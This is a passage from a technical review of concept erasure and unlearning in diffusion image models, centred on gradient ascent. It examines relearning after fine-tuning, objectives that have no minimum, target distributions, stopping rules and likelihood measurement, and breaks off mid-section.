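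Whether this shows that the knowledge remained in the erased model depends on which network supplied the target. Liu and Zhang write $\theta'$ for the erased model but $\theta$ in the target, although they describe the method as drawing on signals within the erased model. If $\theta$ means the original model, the fine-tuning copied the concept of churches from a network that had never lost it. If the erased model supplied its own target, the recovery is much stronger evidence that the concept was only hidden.

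DreamBooth has a similar weakness, because it is designed to teach models new concepts. After DreamBooth, the average CLIP score for painters' styles in ESD models was 0.666, three times the unedited model's 0.219. A model can't recover more of a style than it had, so the fine-tuning must have added something. DreamBooth can also make a model draw a concept less often. UCE models still drew golf balls in 68.5% of images, and DreamBooth training on golf balls reduced this to 15.0%.

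A model may also relearn an erased concept quickly because it still has harmless, related concepts that nobody meant to erase. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is part of the reason models edited by ESD, SDD, UCE and RECE relearn easily. In one example, an ESD model produces Thomas Kinkade's style again after 100 steps of fine-tuning on that style. The paper's remedy is to train the model so that relearning the erased concept destroys the related ones.

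### Concepts that return from unrelated pictures

Fine-tuning on pictures without the erased concept is a fairer test, because a model that had truly lost the concept could hardly relearn it from pictures of other things. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They erased automobiles, ships and birds together in one task and a hundred celebrities in another. They then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen concepts of the same general kind, leaving out the erased ones. The table gives the percentage of version 1.4's images that showed an erased concept before and after this fine-tuning.

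| Erasure method | Objects, before | Objects, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2 | 99.0 | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| SDD | 0.0 | 35.5 | 55.6 | 96.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| Scissorhands | 39.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 89.3 |
| SalUn | 83.1 | 91.3 | 36.3 | 93.9 |
| MACE | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The EraseDiff result is the clearest. Its models almost never drew the three objects at first, but later drew them nearly every time without being given any new examples. SalUn's object result is weak evidence because the erasure had mostly failed to begin with.

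UCE was best at keeping concepts from returning after unrelated fine-tuning, although its weakness against textual inversion suggests that it leaves the concept in place. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE resists because it directly rewrites how the text-processing matrices handle the concept's name, which unrelated training is unlikely to change again. So the model must have kept any concept that returns after unrelated fine-tuning, but it may also have kept concepts that don't return.

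To explain the returns, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a linear model that predicts noise as $Wx_t$, with $W$ a matrix. Let $C$ be the set of directions that encode the erased concept and $S$ the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. They prove that the part of the fine-tuning gradient inside $C$ satisfies

$$\|P_C(\nabla_W L_t)\|\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(S,C)}$$

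where $P_C$ keeps only the part inside $C$ and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $S$ and $C$. They conclude that any overlap brings some of the concept back.

This proof supports the hidden-knowledge view less than it seems to. It assumes that erasure succeeded completely, so that $W$ has nothing left in $C$. Fine-tuning would then write the same thing into $C$ as it would in a model that never knew the concept. The bound is also weaker than the conclusion, because $\gamma$ depends on the direction in $S$ that overlaps least with $C$. If any fine-tuning direction has no overlap with $C$, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

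A later experiment suggests that the choice of which weights to change during erasure affects how easily a concept returns. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased golf balls and Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, ESD-x, UCE and Receler, then fine-tuned the models in stages, starting with the concepts closest to the erased one. Golf balls returned to the ESD-u model after only 50 pictures, with a classifier accuracy of 75%, and to the ESD-x model at the fourth stage. Van Gogh's style returned to the ESD-u model at the sixth stage but never to the ESD-x model. Neither concept returned to the Receler models, and UCE had failed to erase golf balls.

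Aladawi and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning can directly restore a concept suppressed by ESD-u because it updates the same weights that ESD-u changed. Gradient ascent can change those weights too. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning should also restore concepts suppressed by gradient ascent, however well the method resists textual inversion.

### Close relatives of gradient ascent

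No published study appears to have tested relearning in Stable Diffusion after plain gradient ascent. The relearning studies described here also don't cover Heng and Soh's Selective Amnesia. SalUn and EraseDiff are loosely related to gradient ascent because they also raise the diffusion loss on images in the forget set, but they do so by training the network toward a different target output.

SFR-on, from *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), is a closer relative of gradient ascent. It combines weighted gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and concentrates the changes on the weights that matter most for the forget set. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a relearning test under the name "Sfront".

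They trained a small model on CIFAR-10 for a million steps, with class labels instead of captions, and erased one class at a time. None of the 1,000 images they generated for the erased label showed that class. They then fine-tuned the model for up to 60,000 steps on only the other nine classes, using either the original training images or new ones from the dataset's test set. The table gives the highest percentage of images in which the erased class reappeared.

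| Erasure method | Fine-tuning pictures | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-on, 2,000 steps | Original | 97.4 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 100 |
| SFR-on, 2,000 steps | New | 36.6 | 64.2 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 99.7 |
| SalUn, 20,000 steps | Original | 18.7 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 81.3 | 65.7 |
| SalUn, 20,000 steps | New | 4.2 | 13.5 | 31.3 | 69.1 | 45.6 |

This result is the strongest evidence that a method based on gradient ascent can leave a concept in the weights. The fine-tuning set contained no deer, yet a classifier found a deer in practically every image the model generated afterwards. SFR-on had also done the most general damage of the methods tested. By about 2,000 steps, its images for the label "automobile" were unrecognisable. A damaged model can evidently still retain a concept, so unrecognisable images of cars do not show that the model has lost the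 concept of a car.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the gradient ascent that Lu and colleagues tested. Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for the concept's return. The ascent term has no minimum, and the retain term keeps the weights close to where they started, so further training returns them to the original solution. Plain gradient ascent has the ascent term but no retain term. But Lu and colleagues stopped after at most 60 steps, which also keeps the weights close to their starting point, and Yuan and colleagues found that shorter erasure was easier to reverse. However, Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuning was long, at 60,000 steps, or 6% of the original training.

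Yuan and colleagues also erased Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ESD, concept ablation, EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands for 1,000 steps each. They then fine-tuned the erased models on generated pictures in other styles. About 400 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo ESD, concept ablation and EraseDiff. SalUn and Scissorhands were more resistant, but at worst the style reappeared in 78% and 60% of images, respectively. An image counted if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions.

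Data unlearning gives a more favourable result for SISS, Alberti and colleagues' method, which has an ascent term. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 300 faces one after another from a model of CelebA-HQ portraits, without retraining the model on any deleted face, and checked at the end whether earlier deletions had held. Of the faces that had at first disappeared, 7.9% had returned with SISS and 53.9% with EraseDiff. The faces that returned tended to be those that, just after deletion, became much easier for the model to denoise when the picture was changed slightly. Most of the SISS deletions lasted, but a single memorised portrait is a much smaller target than everything a model has learned about churches.

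### Relearning in language models

Experiments on language models provide an analogy. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested NPO, a version of gradient ascent with a bounded objective, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems or news articles, the models recovered what they had supposedly forgotten. RMU had looked better than NPO before fine-tuning, but it lost its effect faster. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that harmless data containing none of the forgotten text tends to bring it back, and notes that a model retrained without that text ideally wouldn't recover it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that unlearning acts mostly along the few directions that account for most of the variation in the model's representations,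 and that fine-tuning restores those directions first. A direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma_k^2$ steps to recover, so changes in low-variance directions would last longer.

The explanation approximates the network as linear and assumes that the fine-tuning data share the main directions of the forget set. It could apply to diffusion models, since images of churches and houses presumably share many directions. But a diffusion model predicts a whole field of noise at many noise levels, rather than one word from a fixed list as a language model does, and forgetting a fact may differ from forgetting how something looks. The results make it more plausible that gradient ascent leaves recoverable knowledge in image models, but they don't measure how much.

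### Can sixty small steps delete anything?

Adam-type optimisers, the usual choice for such fine-tuning, move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At Lu and colleagues' rate of $10^{-5}$, sixty steps would move no weight much more than 0.0006 from its starting value. Such a small change seems unlikely to delete what a model learned over many thousands of GPU-hours.

But the weights do not move at random. If each one moves by $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss, the loss changes in one step by approximately

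$$\Delta L\approx\eta\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

All the terms in this sum are positive, and the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million weights, so tiny changes to the weights can add up to a large effect. Huang and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 model forget a class in 50 steps. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single step of gradient ascent is enough to unlearn one training example in a linear model or a small two-layer network.

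The reply shows that a few small steps can change what a model does, but not that they destroy information, because a few small steps can also reverse the change. In one of Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing back celebrities that MACE had erased. Relearning is especially easy after gradient ascent, since fine-tuning on pictures of churches lowers the same loss that the ascent raised. A gradient-ascent model would probably relearn churches quickly, but its speed would be informative only when compared with that of a model that had never seen a church.

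## The case that gradient ascent has no defined end point

On a third view, gradient ascent has no defined end point, whereas both accounts so far assume that it has one and disagree about how much of the church is left there. Ordinary training fits the model to the distribution of the training images, and the loss stops falling once the model matches it. Gradient ascent supplies only a direction in which to change the model. The result depends on the learning rate, the images and above all when someone stops the run, so whether gradient ascent removes a concept can be answered for each run but not in general. George and colleagues observe that most erasure objectives specify no target distribution. Gradient ascent is the extreme case, because its objective also has no optimum.

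### A loss without a ceiling

Take one noised image $x$ at one noise level, and suppose that the network could choose its noise prediction $e$ there without affecting any other prediction. Many combinations of forget-set picture and noise could have produced $x$. Let $m_f$ be the average noise over these combinations. The forget loss at $x$ is then

$$\|e-m_f\|^2+\text{constant}$$

Descent brings $e$ to $m_f$, where the loss is lowest. Ascent drives $e$ away from $m_f$, and nothing limits the distance. With step size $\eta$ and starting prediction $e_0$, the prediction after $k$ steps is

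$$e_k=m_f+(1+2\eta)^k\,(e_0-m_f)$$

The gap grows by the same factor at every step, so the prediction moves away faster as training continues. An Adam-type optimiser would make the growth steadier but would not stop it.

Language models have the same problem. *LUME* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, warns that the unbounded objective can make a model respond to every input with nonsense. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can diverge under gradient ascent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting words.

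The formula also shows that the direction in which the prediction moves depends on the initial gap, $e_0-m_f$. If the original model already predicts the noise in the forget images as well as possible, the gap and the average gradient are both zero. Random variation between batches and the network's small errors then determine the direction. Lu and colleagues ran ascent on images that the original model had generated, together with their prompts, so their runs may have started with a gap close to zero. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would show whether the same dog always replaces the springer spaniel.

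*AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, 2026) gives a reason to expect trouble from a badly chosen update direction. Realistic images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and an update can move a model's prediction along this surface, towards other realistic images, or off it. The paper proves that erasing a concept without a suitable replacement pushes the model almost entirely off the surface. But the proof assumes that such updates point in effectively random directions, and a random direction in a space of 16,384 dimensions is bound to lie almost entirely off a thin surface. The result therefore depends mostly on this assumption. The paper applies the argument to methods such as ESD, but it would also apply to gradient ascent in a random direction.

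### What a retain term changes

Suppose that training lowers the loss on the full dataset and, with weight $\lambda$, raises it on the forget set. At the chosen noise level, let $q(x)$ and $q_f(x)$ be the densities of noised images from the full dataset and from the forget set, and let $m$ and $m_f$ be the corresponding average noises. The contribution of $x$ to the objective is

$$q\,\|e-m\|^2-\lambda q_f\,\|e-m_f\|^2+\text{constant}$$

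When $e$ is large, the terms in $\|e\|^2$ dominate, and their coefficient is $q-\lambda q_f$. If this is positive, the objective is a bowl, and setting its derivative to zero gives the bottom:

$$e^{*}=\frac{q\,m-\lambda q_f\,m_f}{q-\lambda q_f}$$

The average noise is the score times $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so $q\,m=-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla q$, and the same holds for the forget set. Substituting both gives

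$$e^{*}=-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla\log\big(q-\lambda q_f\big)$$

Wherever $q$ exceeds $\lambda q_f$, the best prediction is therefore the score of the difference $q-\lambda q_f$. Wherever $q$ is smaller than $\lambda q_f$, the bowl turns upside down and the objective has no minimum, as with pure ascent. (If the two are exactly equal, the objective is a slope, which has no minimum either unless it happens to be flat.)

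A one-dimensional example shows how narrow the safe range is. Let the "images" be single numbers. Nine tenths of them come from a bell curve centred on 0 and one tenth, the concept to be forgotten, from a bell curve centred on 4:

$$q=0.9\,N(0,1)+0.1\,N(4,1),\qquad q_f=N(4,1)$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ the subtraction leaves $0.9\,N(0,1)$, which rescales to exactly $N(0,1)$, the distribution that a retrained model would learn. With $\lambda=0.3$ it leaves $0.9\,N(0,1)-0.2\,N(4,1)$. This is negative wherever $e^{4x-8}>4.5$, which means above

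$$x=\frac{8+\ln 4.5}{4}\approx 2.38$$

Training diverges there. The table gives the outcome for several weights.

| Weight $\lambda$ | What the objective asks for | Where it has no minimum | Share of the original samples found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | The concept's share falls from 10% to 5.3% | Nowhere | 0% |
| 0.1 | Exactly $N(0,1)$ | Nowhere | 0% |
| 0.101 | No distribution | Above 3.70 | 6.2% |
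| 0.11 | No distribution | Above 3.12 | 8.2% |
| 0.3 | No distribution | Above 2.38 | 10.3% |

Setting the weight one per cent too high removes the minimum for more than half of the concept. The predictions are also wrong before the boundary. For example, at $x=2.3$ with $\lambda=0.3$, the score of the difference is −13.6, while that of $N(0,1)$ is −2.3.

The same thing happens at every noise level, but the boundary changes. Adding noise moves the forgotten peak towards 0. With $\lambda=0.3$, the boundary is at 1.75 when the peak has moved to 2, but beyond 15 when it has moved to 0.1. A sampler that starts from pure noise will therefore get reasonable predictions at first and runaway ones later.

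Many recipes train on the retain set rather than the full dataset. The retain loss already equals the full loss minus the right amount of forget loss, so any further ascent on the forget loss overshoots. In the example, every positive weight on the ascent term leaves a region where the loss has no minimum.

A real network can't choose each prediction separately, so a runaway prediction drags others with it. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) examines the contest between the two sets in terms of the weights. Close to the trained optimum, and leaving aside sampling noise, a training step multiplies any small deviation in the weights by the matrix

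$$I+\eta\,\big[\alpha A_f-(1-\alpha)A_r\big]$$

Here $A_f$ and $A_r$ measure how sharply the forget and retain losses curve, and $\alpha$ is the share of the objective given to ascent. In a direction where the curvature is 1 for the retain loss and 10 for the forget loss, giving ascent a share of one tenth is enough to make deviations grow. Weights that matter a lot for churches and little for anything else are therefore the first to diverge. This helps erasure up to a point, but the deviations keep growing after the model no longer generates churches.

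### Predictions that belong to no distribution

A well-trained diffusion model's predictions are consistent across noise levels because at each level they approximate the score of the same collection of images with a different amount of noise added. Samplers therefore draw from the same distribution whether or not they add fresh noise along the way, provided they take enough small steps.

The difference $q-\lambda q_f$ keeps this property as long as it is never negative. Noising acts on $q$ and $q_f$ separately, so subtracting and then adding noise gives the same result as adding noise and then subtracting. If the difference is negative anywhere, it does not correspond to any distribution of images.

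Pure ascent usually loses the property at once. It pushes hardest where forget-set images are common, so the growth factor in the formula for $e_k$ varies from place to place. Call it $G(x)$. The altered predictions then correspond to the field

$$\nabla\log q+\big(G(x)-1\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{q}{q_f}$$

If $G$ were the same everywhere, this would be the gradient of a single function. But a gradient multiplied by a varying factor is generally not the gradient of any function. The resulting field is like a landscape where a walker can go uphill all the way and end up back at the start, so no assignment of heights, and therefore no assignment of probabilities, fits it.

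The sampler will still follow the field, but the result now depends on how it does so. The number of steps matters because the field can change abruptly. In the Gaussian example with $\lambda=0.3$, a sampler at $x=2.3$ lands at about 2.0 if it moves by 0.02 times the score, but at −0.4, on the far side of the remaining peak, if it moves by 0.2 times the score.

Guidance matters even more. Suppose that ascent has shifted the network's prediction with the caption by $\delta_c$ and its prediction without a caption by $\delta_\varnothing$. Classifier-free guidance with weight $g$ shifts the combined prediction by

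$$g\,\delta_c-(g-1)\,\delta_\varnothing$$

The common guidance scale of $g=7.5$ multiplies an error that affects only captioned predictions by 7.5. The same weights could therefore fail to draw a church at $g=7.5$ and still draw one at $g=1$.

Lu and colleagues found some evidence that an edited model's output depends on the sampler, though not for gradient ascent. ESD-u models drew the erased object in 1.0% of images with the standard deterministic sampler and in 13.0% with an ordinary random one. Two samplers should agree much more closely on an intact model. For gradient ascent, the nearest evidence comes from the noise probe, which rarely brought the object back and did not change what the model drew in place of the spaniel. The third view gives reason to doubt that other substitutes are as stable. A direct test would take little compute. It would generate images from one gradient-ascent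 model with both samplers, several step counts and several guidance weights, and compare what appears in place of the church.

### A bound that can fall by itself

Even where ascent stays under control, the quantity it changes is only a stand-in for likelihood. Heng and Soh object that lowering the ELBO need not lower the likelihood, and the reason is visible when one writes the likelihood as a sum:

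$$\log p(x)=\mathrm{ELBO}(x)+\text{gap}(x),\qquad \text{gap}(x)\ge 0$$

If the ELBO of a church picture falls by 100, the log-likelihood may have fallen by 100, or it may be unchanged and the gap between the two may have grown by 100. In a diffusion model, this gap reflects how the noising paths used in training differ from the paths the model itself would take to the picture. The network could therefore get worse along the training paths and still produce the picture by other paths.

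Their failed attempt to make a digit generator forget zeros shows that this can happen, but it is weaker evidence about diffusion models. The generator was a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns pictures into codes and a decoder that draws pictures from codes. Training can lower the ELBO of zeros by damaging the encoder, which isn't used to generate pictures. Training can't lower a diffusion model's ELBO in this way, because the noising process that takes the encoder's place is fixed. How much of a fall in a diffusion model's ELBO reflects a fall in likelihood still has to be measured.

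Heng and Soh arrive at ascent from Bayes' rule, which gives, for weights $\theta$,

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)=-\log p(D_f\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r)+\text{constant}$$

The minus sign makes the optimiser lower the likelihood of the forget set. In the exact formula this is harmless, because the second term contains $+\log p(D_f\mid\theta)$, which cancels the negative term. Nobody can compute the second term for a large network, so Heng and Soh replace it with a penalty for moving important weights away from their original values. This penalty offsets the ascent term only approximately.

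Selective Amnesia remedies this by replacing ascent with training that makes a surrogate distribution $s$, such as random pixels, more likely under the concept's caption. This training raises a lower bound on the surrogate's likelihood, which guarantees that the likelihood is at least that high, so the original objection no longer applies. The method keeps the penalty on changing important weights and also rehearses other concepts on images generated beforehand.

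Their theorem assumes that the original model fits the data perfectly. It then guarantees that the model which best fits the surrogate gives the forgotten images a likelihood no higher, on average, than the original did. This is less than it seems, because no model can beat a perfect fit. The inequality would hold for any weights whatever, including the untouched original. A corollary is more informative. If the new model also fits the surrogate perfectly, the average log-likelihood of the forgotten images falls by exactly

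$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{s(x)}\right]$$

When a model that has learned a concept is retrained to produce a surrogate instead, the average log-likelihood it assigns to the concept's images falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the concept is $N(4,1)$ and the surrogate is $N(0,1)$, the fall is 8, and the training objective does not push it further. Pure gradient ascent sets no such limit on the fall.

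In a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, Heng and Soh replaced airplanes with random pixels. The probability that a classifier gave to "airplane" fell from 0.979 to 0.156, where guessing evenly among the ten classes would give 0.1. The FID for the other nine classes was 9.08, compared with 9.46 for a model trained on those nine alone. Without the rehearsal, FID rose to 126 and the airplane probability was still 0.737. In Stable Diffusion, they replaced two film actors with ordinary middle-aged people. For one of the actors, only 5.8% of the pictures lacked a face, compared with 34.7% for ESD-x, whose training doesn't specify what should appear instead.

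The end point is well defined, but researchers choose it, and it applies only to the concept's own caption. The theorem doesn't limit how likely the model still is to generate a church with a different prompt or no prompt.

### Targets stated in advance

A stricter remedy is to first specify the whole distribution the edited model should have, and then look for a training method. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, ask which distribution $p$ stays closest to the original $q$ while keeping a set distance from the concept's distribution $q_f$. The answer depends on how one measures closeness and distance, and they derive three formulas. The table applies each one to the Gaussian example.

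| Target | Requirement | Formula, up to rescaling | Result in the Gaussian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_f)$ is at least a set amount | $q^{1+a}/q_f^{\,a}$ | With $a=0.25$, the peak at 4 all but disappears and the peak at 0 moves to about −1 |
| Difference | $\mathrm{KL}(q_f\,\Vert\,p)$ is at least a set amount | $q-a\,q_f$ | With $a=0.1$, exactly $N(0,1)$ remains |
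| Exponential tilt | The average of $q_f$ over generated images is at most a set amount | $q\,e^{-a\,q_f}$ | With $a=10$, the concept's share falls from 10% to about 1.4% and the peak at 0 stays in place |

Khalafi and colleagues illustrate the targets with a mixture of three Gaussians in the plane, one of which they erase. The ratio pushes the two retained peaks away from the erased one. Its factor $1/q_f$ grows without limit with distance from the concept, so it favors moving even images that don't contain the concept further away. The exponential tilt leaves the retained peaks where they were, because $q_f$ is nearly zero there, which makes the exponential nearly 1. When the two methods made the erased peak equally unlikely, the tilt stayed closer to the retained distribution.

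The target of ESD is the ratio. If pure ascent changed every prediction at the same rate, $e_k$ would be the score of $q^G/q_f^{\,G-1}$ with a $G$ that keeps growing, so ascent would pass through a series of ratios. When ascent is combined with ordinary training, the target is the difference. Khalafi and colleagues give this combination an end point by adjusting the weight during training, raising it while the model is too close to the concept and lowering it when the model is further away than required. They prove that the difference is never negative at the optimal weight, because otherwise the objective would be minus infinity.

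The proof doesn't guarantee that every target divergence can be reached. In the Gaussian example, the model that has forgotten the concept perfectly has a divergence of 8 from it, and no allowable weight reaches a target of 20. The optimiser can only approach 20 by making an ever smaller part of the concept ever more improbable, which raises the average divergence without making the model forget anything more.

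Fixed weights are usually far outside the allowable range. Khalafi and colleagues used adjustable weights to remove three faces from a model of CelebA-HQ portraits, and for comparison ran the same training with one fixed weight for all three. The weights started at 0.01, though each face makes up only 1/30,000 of the dataset. At low noise levels, where a noised portrait resembles few other images, a weight of 0.01 is about 300 times the safe one. The fixed-weight runs produced usable models because training ended and the learning rate was small. The adjustable weights did less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

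Even when the target is defined, a network may fail to reach it. Khalafi and colleagues expect the network to fall well short when the erased and retained concepts are entangled or when the target requires a sharp drop in density. Their exponential-tilt training sometimes diverged on Stable Diffusion, and they report only the runs that converged. An explicit target therefore doesn't guarantee a stable method, but it does let a researcher tell when a run has failed to reach it.

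TILDE, the method of George and colleagues, also uses an exponential tilt, but measures the concept with CLIP instead of a density. For a prompt $y$, the target is

$$p^{*}(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{original}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

The energy $E(x)$ is zero for any image whose similarity to descriptions of the concept is below a threshold, and rises steeply above it. If the concept is churches, two pictures of barns below the threshold keep their relative odds however strong the penalty is. To reach the target, the network learns a correction to the score that steers each partly denoised image towards outcomes with low energy. The penalty stops affecting the image once it is on course for an outcome below the threshold.

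Under this definition, what counts as a "church" depends on CLIP and a threshold. The definition also has an odd effect on prompts that name the concept. If 98 of every 100 pictures for "a photo of a church" show churches, a strong penalty gives nearly all the probability to whatever the other two showed, which may be little more than the original model's mistakes. There is no particular reason to expect a retrained model, which is their ideal, to reproduce those mistakes.

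Training towards a replacement concept is simpler because the loss has a minimum. The edited network's prediction for "church" should match the original network's prediction for, say, "building", and the squared difference between them can't fall below zero. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* that other measures of the difference have the same optimum, but training approaches it differently. One measure, based on the Hellinger distance, multiplies the gradient by $e^{-\text{error}}$, so training barely changes very wrong predictions. A similar factor would also make ascent's updates smaller as the error grew. But all very wrong predictions would then score about equally well, so the loss would still not define a particular prediction to train towards.

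All these targets describe what a model should draw. A network could match any of them exactly and still keep in its weights most of what it needs to draw a church, so a defined end point doesn't by itself show that the concept has been removed rather than hidden.

### Does stopping early solve the problem?

In practice, gradient ascent runs for a finite number of steps, and a run that stops in time could end close to the right distribution even though its objective has no minimum. Lu and colleagues stopped after at most 60 steps, and their models resisted most probes while still drawing other objects about half the time. Divergence is also slow when the excess of ascent is slight. In the Gaussian example, the force driving the prediction away at the centre of the forgotten peak is nearly 300 times weaker at $\lambda=0.101$ than at $\lambda=0.3$.

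It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) tested the method on image classifiers, which are practical to retrain. It compared the predictions of 100 edited models with those of 100 retrained ones, over many learning rates and training lengths. Most runs either stayed close to the original model or broke it. When the images to be forgotten were the most influential in the training set, no run showed any sign of forgetting. With just ten random images, some runs of plain ascent came close to the retrained models, but only at certain learning rates and for part of the training. A researcher without retrained models for comparison couldn't have identified those runs. Different images also reach the right level of forgetting at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all.

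Some forget sets do have a stopping rule. If the images are a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without them should do as well on them as on any unseen images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, for 500 random images, the chance that the model's accuracy on the two sets differs by ten percentage points or more is below one in 10,000. Training could therefore stop when the forget loss equals the loss on unseen images. Nobody has a comparable figure for a concept such as churches. A model trained without church images would presumably still predict the noise in a picture of a church fairly well, but finding out how well would require training one.

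Stopping early doesn't help if the first step goes the wrong way. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found such cases in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, with equal weight on ascent and descent. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data, and a feature occurs in 50% of the retained examples and 40% of the forgotten ones. In their solution, the classifier's reliance on the feature depends on a quantity that is 0.499 before unlearning and 0.5 after retraining. Ascent and descent together drive it towards 0.1. Every step moves the classifier further from the retrained model, so doing nothing would be better. An image model might have the same problem when it unlearns churches, if many pictures of churches include sky. Retraining without those pictures would leave the model's skies almost unchanged, but ascent could degrade them.

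These experiments concern classifiers and judge success by the retraining standard. Someone who only wants churches to stop appearing can accept a model that overshoots that standard. For that purpose, the results of Lu and colleagues still hold, but they are specific to the stopping points used. The researchers chose those points to limit damage to the whole model, so they differed sixfold between concepts. This is sensible, but it requires inspecting the finished model first, and it doesn't show that the forgetting is complete.

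Their measurements during training also fit the view that ascent has no end point, since the average image kept changing for as long as gradient ascent ran but levelled off under ESD. The substitute that a gradient-ascent model draws may therefore depend as much on the number of steps as on anything in the original model. Running the same probes on copies saved after 20, 40, 60 and 120 steps would show how much the number of steps matters.

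## What likelihood measurements show

If gradient ascent removes something from a model, the model should assign a lower likelihood to pictures of it. By the retraining standard, that likelihood should be about the same as under a model that never trained on those pictures. Researchers have tested both predictions on small models, computing the likelihood directly instead of bounding it with the ELBO. Ascent lowered the likelihood, but to far below the retrained model's level, and it ruined the rest of the model.

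### Following a picture back to noise

Rusanovsky's inversions ran the deterministic sampler backwards, from a picture to its starting noise. The same route gives the picture's likelihood. With very small steps, the sampler's path obeys a differential equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=v(x,t),\qquad v(x,t)=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\,\big[x+s_\theta(x,t)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the score and $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which noise enters at time $t$. Sampling follows the path from $T$ down to 0, and inversion follows it from 0 up to $T$. The density of the noise at the end is easy to compute, so all that remains is to find out how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) does this with a change-of-variables formula:

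$$\log p(x_0)=\log p_T(x_T)+\int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt$$

The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ is the rate at which a small region around the path expands. If a tiny region around a picture expands into a large region of noise, many starting noises lead to something close to that picture, so the picture has a high likelihood under the model.

The divergence is expensive. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), an exact value takes one backward pass through the network per dimension. A colour portrait of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 dimensions, and the solver needs the divergence at every step along the path. Hutchinson's estimator gets round this with a random vector $z$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

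$$\nabla\!\cdot v=\mathbb{E}_z\big[z^\top J z\big]$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $v$. One backward pass gives one unbiased estimate, and averaging several reduces the error.

People usually call the result the exact likelihood. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that for diffusion models it is typically only approximate, because the learned score and the numerical solution are both approximate. Errors in the score matter less when judging an edited model, since the aim is to find out what that particular network generates. The formula holds for any smooth $v$, even one that isn't the score of any distribution, so it still works after ascent, and Heng and Soh's objection to the ELBO doesn't apply to it. But it describes only the deterministic sampler, which may no longer agree with one that adds noise.

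Researchers report the NLL in bits per dimension, so small differences correspond to large ratios in likelihood. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and one extra bit per dimension makes it $2^{784}$ times less likely. On the usual scale for images with 256 brightness levels, a model that generates uniform static would score 8 on every picture. The NLL is useful for comparing two models on the same picture. Comparing different pictures is much less informative, because models tend to assign higher likelihood to simple pictures than to complex ones. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) observed this tendency on CIFAR-10 with a close relative of diffusion models.

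### A T-shirt among the digits

Alberti and colleagues made that comparison with a retrained model, which few studies do. They trained a small diffusion model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, plus one picture of a T-shirt that made up 1% of the training examples. The model drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its images. They then tried to make this model forget the T-shirt, and trained another from scratch on data without the T-shirt.

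The T-shirt's NLL was 1.00 under the original model, 6.17 under the retrained model and 15.79 after 100 steps of gradient ascent. Ascent therefore raised it nearly three times as much as retraining did. The Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each image clearly and the images cover many classes, fell from 9.6 to 1.3, close to its minimum of 1. The model had evidently stopped drawing recognisable digits.

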